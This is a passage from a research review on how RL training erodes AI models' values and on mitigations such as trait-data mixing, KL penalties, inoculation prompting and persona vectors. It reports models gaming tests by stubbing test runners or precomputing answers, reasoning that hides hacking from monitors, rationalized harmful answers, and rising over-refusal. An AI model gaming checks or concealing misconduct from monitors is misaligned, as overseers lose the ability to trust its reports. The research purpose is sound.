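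The researchers also used RL to train the models that had learned the second and third constitutions on coding tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, and the difference between them was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Some effects of the earlier training lasted outside the rewarded behavior. For example, on short written tasks with an exploitable grading rule, these models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same RL. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values lasted in earlier studies because the later RL hadn't rewarded behavior that went against them.

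The experiment used one model with 20 billion weights and trained it on each constitution only once. It also deliberately rewarded harmful answers, which ordinary mathematics RL would not do. The third constitution is a weak example of moral explanation, because loyalty to a country is an odd reason not to hurt people. A fuller account of why harm matters might hold up better.

Some evidence also suggests that the models did not base their rules on the reasons they gave. The preference for America often faded during later RL, while the preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived. The constitution that derived the cheese preference from the preference for America preserved the two no more consistently than the other constitutions did. A model that relied on the derivation should have tended to lose both preferences together, so the models may have learned the rule and its justification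 as separate facts.

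## Can a small share of alignment data during reinforcement learning prevent drift?

Values that a model learns before RL only affect where it starts, and a long run may undo them. Developers could instead keep rewarding good conduct while the model learns to solve tasks. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of an ordinary RL mixture with conversations in which the model is rewarded for what they call beneficial traits. According to their blog post, they used no synthetic document finetuning beforehand, so the effects don't depend on the methods in the previous two sections.

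### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers chose fifteen traits based on recurring concerns in alignment research. Some are familiar, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (staying open to correction or shutdown). Others are closer to professional judgment. "Constraint-honest pragmatism" means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, and "dense usefulness" means fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer.

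A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, which ranged from medicine and law to music and games. For example, a test of truthfulness in medicine might require the assistant to correct an unsupported claim, and a test of "downside-aware planning" in engineering might involve rolling out a risky firmware update in stages. The team steered the model towards cases with competing interests, adversarial framing or uncertain facts, where neither a refusal nor generic helpfulness would be enough. Each conversation came with criteria describing a good response and the mistakes to avoid.

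The team then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. One learned from 95% standard RL data and 5% trait data, and the other, the baseline, learned only from standard data. On new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait model 0.607. The trait model scored higher on all seven. Corrigibility had the lowest baseline score, 0.264, and reached only 0.468 in the trait model.

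A model should improve at what RL rewards, so the results on 53 evaluations that the team did not use in training are more informative. These evaluations covered deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety, health and mental health. The trait model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The trait model was less deceptive when using tools, for example, although the trait data had not explicitly trained it to use tools well.

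Some of these evaluations may be more similar to the trait data than they appear. Alignment scores generally correlate only weakly across OpenAI's models, but the trait score correlated at 0.84 with DeceptionBench, one of the external tests, and at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the tests and the traits may depend on the same underlying tendencies. They consider this part of their hypothesis because it would explain why a small set of traits could improve so many scores.

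### Training in a single domain

Two further experiments reduced the overlap between training and testing. In one, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were significant. The table shows four of the scores, where higher numbers mean better conduct.

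| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The other experiment left health and science out of the trait data. The resulting model still improved on health and mental health tests, including some that used criteria written by physicians, and its gains were similar to those of the model trained on all twelve domains.

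The health-only result looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment from bad medical advice, and the persona theory predicts both. A simpler explanation is that the habit of admitting limits is useful in medicine and elsewhere. To answer medical questions carefully, an assistant has to admit what it doesn't know, and the same habit helps it say honestly when a programming task is impossible.

It's risky to assume that every good trait spreads this helpfully. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open base models on 49 values, one value at a time, using SFT or DPO. They then placed the models in scenarios where two values conflicted and measured how training on one value changed adherence to 66 values. If *a* is a model's adherence to some value before training and *a*′ its adherence afterwards, the effect is

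$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \ \text{ if } a' \geq a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

A score of 0.5 means training closed half of the remaining gap, and −1 means the model no longer followed the value at all. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted *G*, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the internal activity associated with each value predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45, but left most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer who adds a sixteenth trait therefore can't rely on its description to predict what else will change.

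### Other explanations for the gains

The 5% of alignment data changed both the subjects the model talked about and the conduct it was rewarded for. To separate these effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. The trait model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations and the other model on none, so the gains depended on what was rewarded and not just on the conversations.

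This control also makes chance a less likely explanation for the results. The paper's error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so any two models might differ by chance. But all three models trained with trait rewards improved broadly, while the one trained with the generic reward didn't.

#### More refusals

The trait model refused more often than the baseline on the alignment evaluations, at 23.9% compared with 13.2%. Refusals rose from 7% to 40% on a test about emotional reliance, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Some of these refusals were probably appropriate, but refusing ordinary requests more often could be an unintended change in behavior.

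On prompts that neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110. That average is somewhat inflated because seven of the tests measure the trained traits themselves. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. There was almost no difference on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning (+0.002 and −0.003).

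A separate set of tests, designed to measure how well a monitor can detect misconduct, gave different results. The misconduct rate fell from 68.0% for the baseline to 39.4% for the trait model on the scheming test, and from 91.3% to 67.8% on deceptive tool use. But on impossible coding tasks it was about the same for both models (49.7% and 47.3%), even though the main evaluation had shown a large improvement on such tasks. How much agentic conduct improves therefore depends a lot on the test and how it is scored.

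There was no sign on the same tests that the trait model had merely learned to hide misconduct. The monitor's score, the share of misconduct it caught multiplied by the share of good conduct it correctly cleared, was higher for the trait model on all three tests, rising from 0.740 to 0.907 on the scheming test.

#### Recognising tests and pleasing graders

The trait model might also have become better at noticing evaluations. To check, the researchers looked at the 16 evaluations built from real user data, whose prompts should not resemble an artificial benchmark. The trait model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The overall average gain of 9.1 points implies a gain of about 11.5 on the other 37 evaluations. The baseline may already have behaved well on most real prompts, leaving little room to improve, or part of the larger gain may have come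 from recognising tests.

Shared grading habits could explain another part of the improvement. RL trained the model to satisfy written criteria about good conduct, and many of the evaluations also grade whether a response is honest, careful or safe. If their graders tend to reward explicit caveats and a cautious tone, a model could raise its scores in many subjects by adopting that style. Using evaluations from many different researchers reduces this problem, but graders built by different people may still reward the same style. A cautious tone helps less on tests that check what a model did, such as whether it cheated on a programming task.

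Reward-seeking is a related possibility, because a model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

#### Capabilities

Replacing some of the standard data did not measurably reduce capabilities. The trait model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5% for the baseline. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests realistic software engineering, it scored 30.5%, compared with 23.4%. Differences in competition mathematics and instruction following were not significant. The higher programming score is surprising because the trait model had less ordinary training. Trying to solve a task honestly may sometimes work better than looking for a shortcut, but the difference could also be chance variation between runs. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no degradation.

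### Resistance to harmful prompts and finetuning

In the paper, "alignment persistence" means how well good behavior withstands attempts to undo it. One experiment added a prompt that told the model to adopt a persona, then measured the average score on five health and mental health evaluations.

| Persona in the prompt | Baseline | Trait model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives inaccurate medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
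| Gives disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Gives careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The inaccurate medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trait model's by 0.119. The harmful mental health persona lowered the scores by 0.211 and 0.032, respectively. Both differences between the models are statistically significant. The careful persona helped the two models about equally, so the trait model had not simply become worse at following instructions about its role.

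A prompt doesn't change the weights, so this experiment can't show that the traits would survive later training. The tests also resembled the training data, which included conversations about health.

In the second experiment, which did change the weights, the researchers finetuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without prior RL | Fall after trait RL |
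|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait model deteriorated almost as much as the other model on HealthBench. It learned the bad medical behavior but was much less affected elsewhere. If the result holds up, trait RL mainly limits how far misconduct spreads.

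The comparison has a serious weakness, which Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison model had not been through any RL, so the benefit might come from RL in general. A long run of RL might make existing behavior harder to change, whatever it rewarded. Finetuning the compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice would have tested this. Khursheed and colleagues cite the result as compute-matched, but only the prompt experiment was.

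Finetuning on bad advice also differs from capabilities training because it trains the model to imitate harmful answers, whereas a reasoning run rewards correct answers and may accidentally reward some cheating. The paper doesn't report the closest test of persistence, which would be to remove the trait data, continue with standard RL alone, and see how long the gains last.

### Preventing drift or adding good conduct?

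The main results compare the baseline and the trait model at the end of training, so they don't show whether the trait data prevented drift or improved the model beyond its starting point. Suppose the baseline finishes with an honesty score of 0.5 and the trait model with 0.6. If both started at 0.6, the trait data prevented drift that occurred in the baseline. If both started at 0.5, the baseline didn't drift and the trait data made the model more honest.

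The second case is quite possible. Alignment scores rose during ordinary RL in the extended Olmo 3 run and on most of the chat tests in OpenAI's midtraining experiment. A developer might still welcome the extra honesty, but it wouldn't show that the method can counteract a reward that favors dishonesty.

The selection formula gives a rough idea of what that would take. Let ε be the share of each update that comes from trait data, where honest answers earn *A* more reward on average than dishonest ones. In the rest of the data, suppose dishonest answers earn *B* more. Finally, let τ be the fraction of the trait data's effect that carries over to ordinary tasks. Each update then changes the log-odds of honesty on those tasks by about

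$$\eta\left[\varepsilon\,\tau A - (1-\varepsilon)B\right]$$

If *B* is zero, even a tiny share of trait data makes the model more honest. If *B* is positive, honesty increases only when

$$B < \frac{\varepsilon\,\tau A}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If trait data makes up 5% of training (ε = 0.05) and the reward for honesty is large (*A* = 0.6), the trait data can offset an average advantage for dishonesty of about 3 percentage points with perfect transfer, or 1.6 points with half as much transfer (τ = 0.5). At the lower level of transfer, trait data would have to make up a quarter of the training to offset the ten-point advantage in the earlier examples.

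These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores everything else the model learns. But they show why the same 5% could work well in a run with reliable graders and fail in one that often rewards cheating. They also show an advantage over teaching values beforehand. The trait data keeps shaping the model as long as it stays in the mixture, so a longer run doesn't by itself weaken the protection.

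#### When the other rewards favor misconduct

Khursheed and colleagues tested a harder case, RL on coding tasks with loopholes. In some runs, about a quarter of the sampled tokens in each step came from questions about a constitution the models had already learned, and a language model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. Some of the questions were about not gaming a metric. These models still cheated on held-out programming tasks as much as models trained without the questions.

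In the researchers' experiment with harmful requests rewritten as math problems, applying the constitution reward to some of the other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers, but the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps.

In the formula, *B* was large for the programming experiment and τ was probably small, because the constitution questions were single chat exchanges while the cheating took place over many steps with tools. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewarding adherence to the constitution in agentic tasks, or using more of this data, might work better. Every environment in their programming runs was also exploitable, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. It does suggest that good conduct in conversation may not stop a coding agent from cheating when its grader regularly rewards it.

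#### A small share in imitation training

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides clearer evidence that a little alignment data can counter erosion, though for SFT. After training on harmless reasoning tasks, models produced written reasoning that justified complying with dangerous requests instead of refusing them. Including as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety, 5% of an existing safety dataset, made harmful requests rarely succeed without reducing reasoning performance. The models still sometimes began to justify complying.

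A few examples may preserve refusals more easily than good conduct in long agentic tasks. A model can recognise many harmful requests from the prompt alone, but it may discover an opportunity to cheat only after working on a problem for hours.

#### Longer runs and entrenched traits

OpenAI's comparison is also weak evidence about very long runs. Its health results come from step 200, and a short run may not show how far a trait will eventually spread. More capable models may find loopholes late in training that earlier checkpoints never tried, which would raise *B* after a short experiment had ended.

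Jagadeesh and colleagues call their results an "early proof of concept" and want further tests with stronger prompt attacks, longer finetuning and more model families. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* notes that nobody has directly compared OpenAI's trait RL with Anthropic's approach of teaching a constitution, and developers could use both.

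If RL can make good traits harder to remove, it can presumably do the same for bad ones. The paper warns against locking in undesired personas and leaves the choice of values to wider public deliberation. Reinforcing corrigibility too might help, since a model that stays open to correction should be easier to fix if its developers chose the wrong traits. But corrigibility was one of the traits on which OpenAI's recent models remained relatively weak.

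## Which other changes to the reinforcement learning run could limit drift?

Adding trait data to an RL mixture doesn't change the rest of the run, including any tasks that reward cheating. Developers can also penalize the model for changing, fix the faulty tasks, edit the instructions in the training prompts, or intervene in the model's internal activity.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty subtracts a cost from the reward when the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model, usually the checkpoint at the start of RL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives the standard objective, here for a single prompt:

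$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

*R* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

This is the idealized RL update from the discussion of selection, with 1/β as the step size. The penalty therefore limits how far selection can go, no matter how long the run lasts, but it doesn't change which traits selection favors.

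The trait in the earlier example starts in 10% of answers and has a constant ten-point advantage on fresh problems. Without a penalty, it reached 94% after 500 updates and would have kept spreading. With a penalty, its log-odds stop rising once they have increased by (*a* − *b*)/β. If success earns a reward of 1, the trait levels off at 23% for β = 0.1 and at 94% for β = 0.02. The limit has little effect when cheating has a large advantage. If a trick raises the success rate from 2% to 100%, β = 0.02 lets its log-odds rise by 49, enough to make a one-in-a-million trick almost universal.

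A penalty on total change is also a poor guard against rare misconduct. Suppose an agent falsifies its report in 0.1% of episodes, and RL raises the rate to 5% without changing anything else. The divergence for a whole episode is

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

Improving at a task from 50% to 90% success requires a divergence of at least 0.37 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). A harmless change of style that adds 0.001 nats per token produces 10 nats of divergence over 10,000 tokens. Any penalty loose enough to permit useful learning therefore also permits falsification to become 50 times as common. To guarantee that the rate no more than doubled, a developer would have to keep the total divergence below about 0.0004 nats, and the model would learn almost nothing.

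Theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that staying close to the reference model limits how much the probability of hacking can change, but not whether it rises or falls. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* bounds the change in a safety score by the score's covariance with task success, so the guarantee is weak when unsafe answers succeed more often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that the penalty can fail completely when a learned reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Some models then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. A pass-or-fail reward can't produce errors of that size.

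#### Experiments with the penalty

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks with three known exploits. The prompts described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. The paper tested β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and each model learned to hack with most of them.

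In June 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a follow-up by the same three researchers. In three pairs of runs with a 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, the models trained with a penalty of β = 0.02 learned to hack, but their written reasoning matched their actions consistently less often than that of the models trained without the penalty. A model would reason as though it were solving the problem and then submit an exploit. In a Qwen model of the same size, the mismatch rose from about 70% without the penalty to nearly 100% with it.

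The researchers think the models could use these exploits without reasoning about them, so describing an exploit earned no extra reward, and the KL penalty pulled the reasoning back towards the reference model's usual text. Applying the KL penalty only to the final code cut the mismatch by about half. A small direct penalty for mismatched reasoning almost eliminated it, but the researchers are unsure whether such training has side effects. The models whose reasoning revealed the hacking were about three times as misaligned on other tests, so a KL penalty might limit the spread of misconduct while making the hacking harder to detect.

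Penalties have worked better against emergent misalignment in finetuning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that one penalty reduced misalignment outside the training subject by about 95%. Even a small penalty was probably enough to discourage the broader misconduct because it did not improve performance on the training examples, unlike hacking, which earns reward directly.

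The penalty also slowed learning on unfamiliar material. It prevented meaningful learning on the harder levels of an artificial task whose logic differed greatly from the base model's priors, but not on a more realistic task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a one-billion-parameter model, where a larger β kept the model closer to its reference but reduced exploration.

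The penalty can also be faulty in practice. Training code can't calculate the exact divergence over all possible answers, so developers estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* examined four common ways to do this and found that only one gives the correct gradient on average. The version that GRPO made popular does not, and two of the others made training unstable or caused it to collapse. A developer who reports using a KL penalty may therefore not be optimising the objective above.

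### Repairing the training tasks

Repairing a task removes the reward for misconduct, so selection no longer favors it. *Shallow Beliefs* compares broken and repaired versions of the same environment. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also became more misaligned on other tests, such as whether they would frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained on the repaired version did not.

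Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to broader misconduct. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of exploitable programming tasks. Both models learned to cheat often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on six tests of broader misconduct stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. SFT on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned. The researchers suspect that RL taught the models a collection of tricks and only a weak general inclination to cheat. Fixing the exploitable tasks would still have prevented the cheating.

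The faults are hard to find, even for people looking for them. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every task, but both models found one by replacing the programs that ran the tests with dummies that always reported success. On another task, the researchers expected the model to take more processors than it was allowed, but it mostly did long calculations before the timing started and reused the answers during the timed run.

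Developers also cannot rely on models' written reasoning to reveal exploits. gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" before it tried an exploit, but Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi write that it would cheat. UK AISI tested models on environments with known exploits and found that the models could almost always produce an exploit without any written reasoning. UK AISI also cites Anthropic's report that the company's production environments contained the same exploits that Golechha and colleagues used.

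The scale of current runs adds to the problem. Suppose 1% of 100,000 tasks are faulty and a review catches 95% of them, leaving 50. If cheating adds 50 percentage points to the success rate on faulty tasks and makes no difference elsewhere, the review cuts its average advantage over the whole run from 0.5 points to 0.025. In the earlier example, a 5% share of trait data could offset far more than that. But the average is misleading if the model learns to recognise the faulty tasks. It can then cheat on those and work honestly on the rest, so training never penalizes the cheating.

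Developers can also discard attempts in which the model cheated, but that may not be enough. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points to evidence that training on correct results can still increase hacking if the model considered exploits in its reasoning. It also mentions a proposal to let models report tasks they could hack. By the selection formula, a report would have to earn at least as much reward as the exploit. False reports would also have to earn less than honest work, or the model would learn to report difficult tasks instead of solving them.

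### Inoculation prompting

Since some faults will survive any review, developers can try to limit what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the cheating. According to the persona theory, cheating is then much weaker evidence of a dishonest character. Developers leave the instruction out after training.

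The inoculated Llama models in *Shallow Beliefs* behaved as the theory predicts. Their prompts presented hacking as acceptable, for example by stating that passing the tests was the only goal. The models learned to hack, but they scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. The researchers repeated the experiment with five RL runs per condition.

Models taught the same message through documents before RL had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 after hacking, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models with neither documents nor inoculation. Permission therefore seems to work much better in the prompt, where the model can apply it to the current task, than in documents it read earlier.

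Other results are less clear. Golechha and colleagues tried six variants of the prompt on a 7-billion-weight Olmo model, and misalignment was highest on two of their tests when the prompt allowed hacking. This is weak evidence against inoculation because they ran each variant only once and used a KL penalty, which may have reduced misalignment in every case and left little for inoculation to prevent.

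Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by adding prompts that called hacking profoundly unsafe and forbade it. Cheating despite such a prompt should be stronger evidence of a bad character, but misalignment hardly changed. The hack rate fell briefly and then recovered. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the prompt. An instruction may have to affect how the model interprets its task in order to change what the model learns, and RL can teach a model to ignore instructions that would keep it from getting the reward.

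Inoculation adds almost nothing to the cost of training. But it lets the model cheat and may cause it to learn to cheat sooner, since the Olmo model learned to hack soonest when the prompt asked it to. The developer must also know roughly what misconduct the tasks will reward, because a general prompt may not cover a complex behavior.

A model that learns to misbehave only when a prompt permits it may still misbehave after release if a user writes something similar. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers, and an evaluation with ordinary prompts would miss it.

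*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests mixing in examples of the model reporting on itself as a partial remedy. The researchers tested this while finetuning GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which causes emergent misalignment. The self-reports reduced misalignment more than inoculation did, and combining the two also reduced the misconduct that returned under similar prompts. However, the largest amount of self-reports tested increased the number of training examples by 50%. This experiment also used finetuning, so the result may not apply to RL.

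### Shaping the motives a model explores

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats inoculation prompting as one case of a broader strategy. During RL, a model tries different actions, and it may also act from different motives. The paper uses "motives" to mean high-level features inside the model that stay fairly constant between situations and influence how it generalizes, and it doesn't claim that models have feelings.

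Motives that produce the same answers earn the same reward, so the developer has some freedom to choose which one the model practises. For example, a model might pass a badly written test because it has misunderstood the task or because it is looking for exploits. PerMix-RLVR, which adds random personas to training prompts, shows that developers can vary the style of successful answers without changing the reward.

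The main argument for this strategy is that it needn't stop the model from earning reward. When a safeguard blocks an action that earns reward, selection favors any way around it. There is no such pressure against a safeguard that only encourages one of two equally successful motives. Besides using prompts, a developer could filter out attempts with unwanted reasoning, or limit how far the model's internal activity moves in directions associated with a change of persona.

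The proposal calls its evidence suggestive because no experiment has separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions. A model might also learn to give benign reasons for behavior that has other causes. When RL rewarded harmful answers, the constitution-trained models produced such rationalizations, including calling a shiv "just a small weapon". Filtering by stated motive would keep those answers and could reward the rationalizing. The argument also depends on both motives earning equal reward. A model that looks for exploits will eventually find more of them than a model that stumbles on them, and training will then favor looking for them.

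### Persona vectors

Developers can try to avoid relying on what the model writes by measuring its internal activity instead. A persona vector is a direction in that activity associated with a trait such as sycophancy. To find it, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

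For a new response with average activity *h*, the projection *h*·*v*/‖*v*‖ estimates how strongly the model is expressing the trait. If the projection rises between checkpoints on the same prompts, the trait may be getting stronger. Developers can also calculate it for each training example and inspect unusually high-scoring examples before training on them. However, a vector is only useful for a trait somebody has thought to look for, and one found before a long run may describe the later model less well.

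Developers can also use the vector to steer training. They add a multiple of *v* to the model's activity during finetuning and remove it afterwards. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, call this preventative steering. The added vector pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. If this push already supplies the sycophancy in the training examples, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. The method resembles an inoculation prompt that acts on internal activity instead of text.

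*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found in finetuning experiments that persona vectors reduced misconduct outside the training subject by about 95%, as much as the KL penalty did. It still concludes that mixing in carefully chosen safety examples is currently the best defense, partly because the KL penalty can block legitimate learning.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how well steering suppresses a trait that the data directly teaches. They finetuned three instruction-tuned models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%, and then repeated the training with increasing amounts of steering. The table compares no steering with the strongest setting. The last column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests on the HarmBench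 benchmark.

| Model | Trait in the data | Trait level with steering | Harmful compliance, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

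Steering left most of the trait in place in five of the six cases. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within each series, so a developer who checked only capabilities would have seen no side effects. But steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Refusals improved, probably because finetuning on hallucinated answers had damaged them and steering undid some of that damage.

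The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and less consistent. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, but the score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% on another. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

None of these steering results come from RL, where the steered model would write the answers it learns from. Steering it towards cheating could make it cheat more often and so be rewarded for cheating more often. *Shallow Beliefs* warns that inoculation methods can distort training in this way. *VSPO* (2026) does combine steering with GRPO, using the variation that steering creates among answers to train a chosen behavior into the model. Because it aims to control behavior, a developer would still need to test whether the same approach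 prevents unintended changes.

#### When training spoils the measure

Subtracting the projection from the reward would have the same weakness as the trait penalty Soubki and colleagues suggest, because it would not penalize any form of the trait that the measurement misses.

Suppose 10% of answers are flattering and a detector catches nine-tenths of them. A penalty on the detected answers soon eliminates them. The undetected flattery, initially 1% of answers, keeps its ten-point advantage and, with fresh problems and the earlier step size, grows to about 60% of answers after 500 updates. The detector would then find almost no flattery, even though the model flatters far more than it did at the start.

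UK AISI's experiments show that this can happen by accident. Nobody had designed the KL penalty to act on signs of hacking, but it made the models' reasoning less useful for detecting hacking. Limits on internal activity carry the same risk. A note to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* recommends using them only to guide a model between roughly equal alternatives, because RL will probably train the model to get around a limit that blocks something highly rewarded. It also advises developers to record how often and how strongly the limit takes effect, since frequent corrections would show that the reward favors what the limit blocks.

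## Should alignment training come last, and what do developers check during a run?

A developer could also let an RL run change the model and correct its values afterwards, when no further capabilities training would undo the correction. The finished model can also learn from a wider range of situations. For example, it is hard to teach a model to report honestly on ten-hour tasks before it can do them.

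The two main objections to putting alignment training last are that it can reduce the capabilities the model has just gained, and that it may hide a tendency that formed earlier instead of removing it.

### When the order matters

In the simplest version of the selection formula, the order of alignment and capabilities training makes no difference. Suppose honest answers earn 10 percentage points less reward than dishonest ones on capabilities tasks and 60 points more on alignment tasks, and that what the model learns on each kind of task carries over fully to the other. With a step size of 0.1, each capabilities update lowers the log-odds of honesty by 0.01 and each alignment update raises them by 0.06. It takes about 167 alignment updates to cancel 1,000 capabilities updates, whether they come before, during or after the capabilities run.

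But RL can only reinforce answers that the model still gives. A model that starts out honest 99% of the time would be honest about 0.45% of the time after 1,000 uncorrected updates. A late alignment stage that samples 512 answers per update would still get about two honest ones each time. After 2,000 uncorrected updates, it would get roughly one every 10,000 updates, leaving RL almost nothing to reinforce. Mixing alignment tasks into the run would keep honesty from becoming so rare. A developer who waited until the end would probably need SFT, which doesn't have this limit.

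### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (2025) measures how much reasoning accuracy models lose when safety training comes last. Reasoning training had made the models better at reasoning but less safe, and finetuning them afterwards on safety data restored their safety. But finetuning on DirectRefusal, a dataset of refusals, lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.2 points for a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model and by 14.6 points for another model, LIMO. The researchers suspected that data closer to a model's own outputs would do less damage. They also tried SafeChain, a dataset with answers from a larger DeepSeek model, but it reduced harmful answers less in the smaller DeepSeek model than in other models.

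*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax formally. If *J*(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J*(θ) its performance afterwards, then

$$\text{Tax} = \max\left(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\right)$$

Alignment training can also damage capabilities, which is the reverse of value drift. This damage is easier to notice than value drift because developers have better tests of mathematics than of honesty in long tasks, which is a modest argument for doing alignment training last.

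Researchers have found several ways to reduce the loss of capabilities from alignment training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which RLHF harmed translation and reading comprehension, and merging models limited the harm best. The survey concludes that such methods still leave a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists newer methods, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* proposes brief finetuning to teach reasoning about safety, followed by RL on moderately difficult examples with automatically checkable rewards.

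*RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect a smaller loss of capability with RL, since the model would learn from its own answers. Mixing alignment data into the main run may avoid most of the loss. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of capability when trait data made up 5% of an RL mixture.

### Changing the values of a finished model

The *Thomson* project, published in August 2026, amounts to a test of correcting a model's values after post-training. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London started with two Qwen models that their developer had already post-trained, and produced versions with different values, called Snowdon. Their method used contrasting datasets and began by removing from the weights the direction associated with value-laden answers.

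| Score | Qwen3.6 35B | Snowdon-1.1-Small | Qwen3.5 397B | Snowdon-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 78.5 | 91.5 | 51.5 | 85.3 |
| Average over 24 benchmarks | 71.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Coding | 39.8 | 35.6 | 43.9 | 40.9 |
| Adversarial safety testing | 89.2 | 87.7 | 95.9 | 78.8 |

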